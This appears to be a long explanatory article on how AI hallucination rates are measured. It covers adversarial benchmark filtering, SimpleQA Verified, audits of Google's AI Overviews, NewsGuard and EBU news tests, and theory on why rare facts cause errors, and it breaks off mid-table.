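Suppose models X and Y each fail 200 questions in a pool of 1,000, including 100 that both fail. Both have a hallucination rate of 20%. If an evaluator builds a test from the 200 questions X failed, and the models repeat their answers, X's rate rises to 100% and Y's to 50%. If the evaluator used the questions Y failed instead, the rates would be reversed.

A third model, Z, fails 250 questions in the pool, but only 50 of them are among X's failures.

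| Model | Rate on the pool | Rate on the questions X failed |
|---|---|---|
| X (the filter) | 20% | 100% |
| Y | 20% | 50% |
| Z | 25% | 25% |

Z is the worst model on the pool but the best on the test. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial selection because results like this give researchers an incentive to build models that differ from the filter without being better. A developer could do so on purpose, for example by avoiding the filter's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes.

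Bowman and Dahl also point out that filtering out the questions a model answers correctly removes tests of abilities the model already has. A later model that had lost one of those abilities would not score lower, because the test no longer contains questions that need it. They conclude that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

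Using several models as filters reduces the unfairness between them. If an evaluator keeps the 300 questions that X or Y failed, both models have a rate of 67%, so they tie as they did on the pool. Models not used as filters can still have an advantage.

### Experiments with 18 filter models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects on four existing datasets. In two, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other two consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The researchers filtered each dataset using 18 different language models as filters, then tested all 18 models on the filtered versions.

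Their filtering method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representations of the examples, rather than asking the model each question. It removes the examples that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few examples qualify for removal. The remaining questions are hard to answer from those representations.

Filtering made the datasets harder for nearly every model, and stronger filters generally made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI questions, but no model scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues note that some of this change may be noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places.

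Noise is a weaker explanation for the filter models' own drops in rank. Almost every model fell, typically by several places, when it was tested on questions it had filtered, and none rose. The only models that did not fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a test for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model. That model was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. On those rounds' questions, most models scored about as well as random guessing, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse. This evidence is more limited because only two of the 18 models had been targets in such tests.

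These experiments test classification and reading, not factual recall, and they use models from before ChatGPT, so the effects may differ in size on hallucination tests. But they are in the same direction as in TruthfulQA, where GPT-3's score fell far more on the filtered questions than the scores of similar models did.

Phang and colleagues also looked at how often human annotators had agreed on the right answers. The stronger the filter, the less the annotators had agreed on the questions that remained. Some of these questions may be difficult for people too, and others may be ambiguous or labeled with the wrong answer.

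Keeping the questions a model failed tends to raise the share of faulty ones, because a true answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 1% of the pool in the earlier example has wrong reference answers, and the model is always marked wrong on those questions. The four-attempt rule keeps all of them but only 25.7% of the sound ones, so 3.8% of the finished test is faulty. A model that answered every question correctly would still have a measured hallucination rate of 3.8%.

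### What SimpleQA Verified removed

In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. At each stage they recorded the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 99% of the final set, so its F-score there is nearly the same as the share of questions it answered correctly.

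| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| allow one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| remove sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
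| accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The original set was repetitive. For example, it had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of its answers were dates. Dates make up 22% of the answers in the new set, according to Epoch AI's page on the test, *SimpleQA Verified*.

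Correcting faults made the test easier, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4%. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, to leave future models room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 55.6%, which implies that it had answered about 71 of the 73 correctly. Their aim was reasonable, but removing the questions meant that they partly chose how hard the test would be.

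The same three models had also influenced earlier steps. For example, when several questions shared a source page, Haas and colleagues preferred one that all three models had answered wrongly. This may partly explain why they found a higher share of faulty questions than Wei and colleagues, who had estimated that 3% of SimpleQA was faulty. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because of ambiguities and conflicting sources. They may have applied a stricter standard, but their earlier choices had also concentrated the questions that good models appeared to fail.

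Four of the 13 models they tested had significantly different F-scores on the old and new sets. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the filter models, and the two Claude models are successors of another, so the losses look like the penalty that Phang and colleagues found. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor of the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. The new balance of topics could also have contributed to the losses. Claude Opus 4 scored about 32.3% on the original set, ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 31.9%, but fell 5 points behind it on the new set.

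A low F-score doesn't imply a high hallucination rate. Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh on SimpleQA Verified, with an F-score of 28.3%. But because it abstained on 65% of the questions, it answered only 16% of all questions wrongly, the lowest share of any model tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and answered 44% of all questions wrongly.

More recent scores are much higher than GPT-4o's 38%. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro therefore hallucinated on at most 27.9% of all questions, and on fewer if it abstained on some. On the original SimpleQA, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* listed 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, though it is an aggregator's table and so a less reliable source.

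Haas and colleagues also found that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools such as search. The questions are hard to answer from memory but easy to look up. This difference matters when someone enters SimpleQA questions into Google Search.

### The case for hard questions

Test makers have kept using adversarial selection despite these problems, mainly because good models all score about the same on easy questions. Wei and colleagues created SimpleQA when models were already scoring near the maximum on two older question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

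Bowman and Dahl point out that the same proportional reduction in errors is harder to detect when models already score close to 100%. An improvement from 80% to 81% correct removes one error in twenty, and so does an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, but they say the second takes a hundred times as many questions to detect. The standard formula for comparing two independent samples gives a factor of only about 12, because scores also vary less from sample to sample when they are close to 100%. By that formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 25,000 answers from each model in the first case and about 300,000 in the second. Bowman and Dahl would accept larger tests in order to have sound ones, although they estimate that 500,000 carefully annotated examples would cost over $1 million even on optimistic assumptions.

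Hard questions, like flagged prompts, also let an evaluator find faults with less grading. In the earlier example, an evaluator who wants 100 wrong answers to study has to grade about 735 answers to questions from the pool, but only about 220 to the selected questions. Building a selected set of 1,000 questions takes about 3,900 candidates and 15,600 graded answers. Each later model that fails about as often as the filter then gives 460 wrong answers on the set, and getting that many from the pool would take about 3,400 questions. The set therefore saves about 2,400 graded answers per model, and after seven models it has saved more grading than it took to build.

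Bowman and Dahl point out that a random sample of user questions also has a weakness as a test of ability, because people mostly ask a product for things they believe it can do. Someone who wants to find gaps in a model's knowledge therefore has reason to look beyond the questions users ask.

Phang and colleagues don't reject adversarial selection either, but they recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the model that filtered the questions to judge how hard the test is. Lin and colleagues published scores on an unfiltered batch of questions as well, so readers can see roughly how much the filter affected the results.

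Google still uses the method in a newer test, FACTS Parametric. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes starting with questions that reflect the interests of many users, all with answers in Wikipedia, and keeping only those that were still hard for models. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in March 2026, with 78.9%. The test leaves out the popular questions that models answered easily, so the other 21% is not an estimate of how often Gemini fails on popular questions.

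## Google's AI Overviews: from a test score to millions of errors an hour

In April 2026, news sites reported that Google was giving its users tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That number came from multiplying a SimpleQA score by the number of Google searches, not from counting wrong answers.

Google's Gemini models write AI Overviews, the short answers that appear above the links on many Google results pages. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how accurate they are. Oumi entered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to the Times article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% of the time in February, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

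### What Oumi measured

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the procedure. A program typed each question into a browser and took a screenshot of the overview. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It also downloaded the passages the overview cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

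The 91% reflects only whether each overview answered its question correctly. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. Such an overview would pass if the question asked only for his age, so more than 9% of overviews may have contained an error. But the 9% presumably includes overviews that gave no answer at all, which aren't hallucinations.

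HallOumi++ found support for 67% of the claims, but only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Among the correct overviews, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% over the same period, but the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

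An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages its links pointed to, so the support could have been elsewhere on the same page. Gemini may also have used sources that Google didn't list. The 39% is useful to someone who wants to check an overview by following its links, but the other 61% didn't necessarily contain falsehoods.

Oumi also analysed only overviews in which every citation linked to a specific passage that its program could find. It doesn't report how many of the 4,326 searches were left. If overviews with other kinds of citation are less accurate, the 91% is too high.

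### From 9% to 57 million

The number of wrong answers an hour is the product of three quantities:

E = N · c · r

The number of wrong overviews an hour is the number of searches an hour, multiplied by the share of searches that show an overview and the share of those overviews that are wrong. The Times put Google's traffic at more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which is the result if every search shows an overview and 10% of overviews are wrong.

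Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, estimated 616 million inaccurate answers a day, or about 26 million an hour. Chandler used the same number of searches but assumed that only half of them show an overview, which halves the total. The rest of the difference comes from using the measured error rate of 9% instead of a rounded 10%.

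| Calculation | Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| same, without rounding up | 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| Chandler | 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| illustration | 50% | 3% | 8.6 million |
| illustration | 50% | 1% | 2.9 million |

Some searches don't show an overview, as Ortiz (2026) points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, so the assumption that they all do is wrong. This is also why Oumi's program needed its retries. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, left AI Overviews out of *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) because they often didn't appear for news questions. Chandler's figure of 50% is more realistic than 100%, but Chandler gives no source for it.

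Retrying also affects r, because it gives extra weight to questions for which Google rarely shows an overview. Suppose users see an overview on 20% of their searches for one question and on every search for another. With up to five attempts, the program gets an overview for the first question 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If Google tends to withhold overviews when Gemini is likely to be wrong, the retries raise the measured error rate.

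The calculation also assumes that people's searches resemble SimpleQA's questions, that SimpleQA's reference answers are right and that GPT-5 graded the overviews correctly. Google disputed all three assumptions.

### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google's strongest objection, made by its spokesperson Ned Adriance, is that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The Decoder adds in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* that the failure rate is naturally higher on questions chosen because a model had failed them.

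That conclusion is safer for a model that answers from memory than for one that can search, because SimpleQA's answers are easy to look up. The answers to many real searches are harder to find. The Times article opens with a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. SimpleQA leaves out such breaking news, but it also leaves out searches for a shop's website or a weather forecast, where an overview has little to get wrong or doesn't appear. The error rate over all searches is probably below 9%, but Oumi's test can't show by how much.

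The Times countered with Google's own finding that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search. That figure appears to come from a closed-book run of SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected version of the test, so it doesn't help estimate the error rate on ordinary searches.

Oumi responded to the objection about representativeness by saying that Google preferred SimpleQA Verified, and that Gemini models' scores on the two tests are within about 3% of each other. This didn't really answer the objection, because SimpleQA Verified is a selection from the same questions and is no more representative of user traffic. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid", but defended outside evaluations as a check on companies' own claims.

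Google is also right that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. OpenAI estimated that roughly 3% of the test's questions are faulty. If AI Overviews answered all of these correctly but were marked wrong, the faulty questions would account for a third of the measured 9% error rate, and the true rate would be about 6%.

Oumi's reply that the scores are similar doesn't rule this out, since 3 points is a third of the 9% in dispute. The similarity is also partly a coincidence, because Google's corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and removing easy questions lowered it again.

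Google's remaining complaint was that one AI had graded another. Oumi correctly replied that people can check a sample of a judge's decisions and allow for its errors. But it gives results only for HallOumi, which had no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 accurate overviews. With a sample that small, the result is compatible with false positives in up to 11% of overviews, and the check concerns the 39% figure, not the 91%. Oumi reports no error rate for the model that judged correctness, and calls that model GPT-5 in one part of its post and GPT-4 in another. Still, comparing an overview with a short reference answer, such as a year, is fairly easy, so the judge's mistakes are a smaller concern for the 91% than the choice of questions.

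### What the figures support

Oumi's results show that in February 2026, when Google showed an overview for a SimpleQA question, the overview lacked the expected answer about 9% of the time. This is a narrower claim than the headlines made. The rate may have changed since Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May.

The improvement since October is more certain, because Oumi used the same questions in both rounds. Faulty reference answers may even have hidden some of it. If they added 3 percentage points to the measured error rate each time, the true rate fell from about 12% to 6%, a reduction of half instead of the apparent 40%. The Decoder notes that the study didn't address whether people learn more from overviews than from ordinary links.

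"Millions of errors an hour" may well be true even if SimpleQA is much harder than ordinary searches. With overviews on half of all searches, an error rate of 0.7% would produce 2 million wrong answers an hour. "Tens of millions" is less certain, because even 10 million would require an error rate of 3.5%.

To measure how often AI Overviews are wrong in real use, an evaluator would need a random sample of actual searches, with common searches appearing as often as they do in Google's traffic. The evaluator would also need a record of whether each search produced an overview and exactly what the user saw, because repeating a search seconds later can produce a different answer. Fact-checkers could then check every claim in the overviews and grade how serious each error is.

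The sample wouldn't have to be larger than Oumi's. If half of searches show an overview, 4,000 searches would give 2,000 overviews. With a true error rate of 3%, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. Google could draw such a sample from its logs, while outsiders would need volunteers to share their searches. Sap told Ortiz that he worries most about wrong answers to health questions, which are hard to study without knowing what people ask. A random sample of 4,000 might contain too few health searches, so the evaluator should sample extra ones and weight them by their actual share when calculating the overall rate.

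### The EBU and BBC study: questions from real audiences

The EBU and the BBC started from real searches, but they tested chatbots, and only on news. They took the questions that BBC audiences searched for most, added data from the EBU, and chose the 30 that the largest number of participating broadcasters had covered. They didn't consider difficulty. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

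In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 responses and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. This isn't a hallucination rate, because it includes more than factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of responses, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Excluding misquotations, about 17% of responses had significant accuracy issues.

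| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without misquotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst on the headline measure but had the fewest significant factual errors, so a reader who mistook the 76% for a hallucination rate would get the ranking wrong.

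Even the 17% is not the rate a typical user would see when asking about news. All 30 questions count equally, however many people ask each one. The broadcasters also put an instruction before each question, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because they wanted to see how the assistants handled the broadcasters' own journalism. Ordinary users are unlikely to type such an instruction.

The weights matter because the results varied so much between questions. Not counting sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup matches and in 48% of responses about whether Trump was starting a trade war. If the rates for individual questions typically lie about 10 points from their average, that average has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Collecting more responses to the same 30 questions wouldn't reduce that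 margin.

The choice of questions also complicates the comparison with an earlier BBC study. Among the BBC's own responses, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Some of this improvement may come from easier questions. The EBU and BBC had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which are difficult for assistants. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. With 362 responses in one round and 237 in the other, that drop could be due to chance.

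### NewsGuard: one falsehood, three prompts

For the *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, choose ten false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts about each. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a "malign" prompt asks the chatbot to help spread it, for example by writing a news story. The analysts then record whether the chatbot debunked the claim, repeated it or gave no useful response.

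Many of NewsGuard's headline figures combine the three styles, but *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports each style separately for Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot. The ten claims were about the war in Iran.

| Prompt style | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| innocent | 10% | 10% |
| leading | 60% | 70% |
| malign | 80% | 90% |
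| all prompts | 50% | 57% |

The combined 50% is correct only if a third of users ask neutrally, a third assume the falsehood and a third want to spread it. If 90% of prompts were innocent, 9% leading and 1% malign, the English rate would be 0.9 × 10% + 0.09 × 60% + 0.01 × 80% = 15.2%. But each style has only ten prompts, so the 10% for innocent prompts comes from one response, and its 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 45%.

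The malign prompts also measure compliance rather than hallucination. A propagandist who asks for a false news story and gets one hasn't been misled by the chatbot, although people who later read the story may be. The 80% is how often Le Chat helps with such requests. That is reasonable to test, but it doesn't belong in an average of how often Le Chat misinforms its own users.

NewsGuard defends the leading and malign prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* as reflecting real use, and says it has seen both in practice. That justifies testing them, but not giving each a third of the weight. Innocent prompts aren't typical either, because NewsGuard chooses claims that are already circulating and may be hard to check. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) describe asking 11 chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent cargo planes carrying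 military aid to Iran. Six repeated the false claim as fact, although the question didn't assume it was true.

NewsGuard's results over time also depend on what counts as a failure. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard attributes to chatbots searching the web. NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the rate of false claims rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near-doubling in the headline. Some of that increase may also come from changes in the claims tested, since NewsGuard chooses claims that are spreading in the month of the audit.

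In a newer test, NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and put them to search engines as well as chatbots (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots did "surprisingly well", but NPR advised more caution with the AI summaries that some search engines show above their results. A chatbot's good result is therefore weak evidence that a search engine's summaries are reliable, even on the same questions.

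## PopQA and its successors: popular subjects against obscure ones

SimpleQA chose questions by checking which ones a model failed. Evaluators can instead choose them by how well known the subject is, which doesn't depend on any model's answers. Models are generally less accurate on obscure subjects. Because most subjects are obscure but most questions are about a few popular ones, the measured rate depends heavily on whether the evaluator gives equal weight to each subject or to each question.

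### How to measure popularity

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Mallen and colleagues sampled facts of 16 kinds, such as birthplaces and film directors, and turned each into a question with a template. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

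Page views are only an indirect measure of how often a model saw a subject in training. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, examined the training data directly. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is imprecise. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. The method also requires access to the training data, which companies often keep private.

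Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, measured popularity differently for each source, for example by votes on the film site IMDb or by the number of facts a database holds about a subject. They sorted the subjects by popularity and split them into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. On IMDb, the head has 767 titles, the torso has 4,113, and the tail has over 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles.

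Page views seem to be a reasonable substitute for the missing training data. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that 22 models assign to a subject's name and found an average rank correlation of 0.70.

A popular subject can still have obscure facts. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models for the names and founding years of institutions and places. For the least prominent, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26%. For the most prominent, they gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47%. Li's explanation is that a famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, few of which say when it opened.

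### The accuracy curves of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA's questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects it scored 19%, which implies about 41% on the rest. A smaller open model with 20 billion parameters scored 25% overall and 16% on the same 4,000 questions, which implies about 29% on the rest. GPT-3 therefore led by about 12 points on the more popular subjects and only 3 on the least popular ones. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mainly memorise more about popular subjects.

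Kandpal and colleagues found a similar curve for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant training documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder.

To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. Extrapolating from BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts without search.

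Unlike those two studies, *Head-to-Tail* measured hallucination separately from abstention, by telling models to answer "unsure" when they weren't confident. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares of correct and hallucinated answers.

| Model | Subjects | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
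| GPT-4 | torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B | tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4's accuracy halved from the most popular subjects to the most obscure, but its hallucination rate over all questions also fell, because it abstained on almost two thirds of the questions about the most obscure subjects. Llama 2 abstained about equally often in all three groups, so it hallucinated more as subjects became more obscure. Lower accuracy on obscure subjects therefore leads to more false statements only if the model keeps answering.

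### Has the gap narrowed?

Without search, recent models correctly answer many more questions about obscure subjects than their predecessors did. Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. In the hardest tiers, the model often has to identify the field and work of a computer scientist with few citations. On the sixth tier, GPT-5 scored 43.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. The strongest models already answered nearly all questions in the easiest tiers correctly, so the gap between those tiers and the sixth shrank by more than 20 points. On the seventh tier, the best models still score only about 22% to 28%.

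The tiers measure obscurity only roughly, because Li assigned questions to them partly by which models could answer correctly. A question belongs in the sixth tier if Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it correctly and a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, did not. This inflates Gemini's score on that tier, and Li excludes it from the main comparison. But the tiers follow popularity to some extent. The median researcher in the third tier has 6,859 citations, compared with 325 in the seventh.

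Li's scores also count both abstentions and wrong answers as zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% overall, down from 73.5% for Opus 4.6, probably because it declined to answer more often, and its hallucination rate may well have fallen. Wrong answers were most common on founding years, where any four-digit number in a plausible range looks like a reasonable answer. They made up 37% to 47% of responses on founding years, compared with under 1% on capitals.

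Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, investigated whether models lack obscure facts or just fail to recall them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared. If the model could supply the fact, they counted it as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model. They then asked about the fact without the surrounding text.

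GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. In leading models, the gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few points for encoding, but often more than 25 points for recall. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and helped most with difficult cases such as obscure facts.

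The recall test was strict. A model had to answer four questions about each fact, and two of them reversed the direction, such as asking which band first played at a club instead of where the band first played. Developers also probably favour Wikipedia in training. A fact that appears only in a local newspaper is more likely to be missing altogether.

Some recent results show a model making more errors on popular subjects than on obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 subjects into three popularity groups, using the number of Wikidata statements about each. Precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, rose with popularity from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2 but fell from 69% to 62% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also covered 47% of the known facts about popular subjects, against 34% for obscure ones, so its answers may have included more lower-confidence details. An evaluator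 who counted wrong claims would find GPT-5.4 less reliable on popular subjects, though it gave a fuller account of them.

Search should narrow the gap further, because a model can look up what it hasn't memorised. In the PopQA experiments, adding one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 points. Its answers went from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on another 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions that GPT-3 newly got right, but for only 14% of those it newly got wrong. The gains came mainly on unpopular subjects. On popular ones, Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped little or did harm, because GPT-3 could already answer those questions and the paragraph could mislead it.

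Haas and colleagues found near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models could search. Annotators had found sources for every question on at least two websites, so these scores don't measure how models do on subjects that hardly any page covers. Kandpal and colleagues found that even systems with retrieval did somewhat worse when fewer documents were relevant.

The gap in accuracy has therefore narrowed for facts documented well enough for an evaluator to check. It's less clear that users now read fewer false statements about obscure subjects, because that also depends on how often models abstain and whether search finds a good source.

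### Why rare facts lead to hallucinations

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason to expect errors on rare facts even if the training data contain no mistakes. Their argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear just once. Each of those 200, but none of the rest, would have been new to someone who had read only the other 999. About 20% of further statements of the same kind should therefore concern people whose birthdays the data never mentioned.

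The 200 birthdays that appear once serve only to estimate how much is missing. The model may have memorised them, so they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

Birthdays are arbitrary, in that no pattern in other people's birthdays helps predict a new one. A model that guesses the birthday of someone it has no information about will be right about once in 365 times. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate the text in its data. If that text usually gives a date after "was born on", the model will too, whether or not it has learned the correct date. Its hallucination rate on birthdays should then be at least roughly 20%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which all appear many times in the data and which models rarely get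 wrong.

Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025 that allows for prompts and abstentions. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the singleton rate, the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know", divided by N. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt is m, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the answers to which the model assigns high probability appear in the training data and in the model's output.

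With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or 18% − δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90%, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so a much higher bound is impossible under the same assumptions.

### What the argument assumes

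The proof requires each correct answer to be random and independent of the others. Many real facts don't meet this condition. For example, a person's name gives some evidence of their nationality. Kalai and Vempala's original version instead assumes that the statements missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true. It allows these probabilities to differ somewhat, but does not cover cases where a few unseen statements are much more probable than the rest.

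The bound also applies only if people's prompts are distributed like those in the training data. Suppose the 800 other birthday statements concern just 50 famous people. The data then cover 250 people, of whom 200, or 80%, appear once, but the singleton rate is still 20% because it counts statements. An evaluator who chose people at random from a civil register would ask mostly about people the data never mention, so the 20% wouldn't be a useful estimate of the error rate.

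A model could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" whenever it had no information. But if its training data rarely contained that reply, its answers would no longer match that data, and δ in the bound would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so the bound doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for a finished chatbot.

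Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the argument in simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less well calibrated and halved hallucination in some cases. The simulations support the theory but don't show how much of a commercial model's hallucination it explains.

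The singleton rate can set a minimum for errors in pretraining, but it leaves much of the observed gap between popular and obscure subjects unexplained. BLOOM's accuracy more than doubled between facts with about 10 relevant documents and those with about 10,000, yet all these facts probably appeared several times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on such facts. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, and the results from Calderon and colleagues suggest failures of recall are another.

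### Per query or per subject

Suppose people ask a chatbot about 1,000 subjects. 80% of their questions are about the 100 most popular subjects, and the chatbot gets 5% of those questions wrong. The other 20% are about the remaining 900 subjects, and the chatbot gets 40% of those wrong.

| Weighting | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| each query counts equally | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% | 12% |
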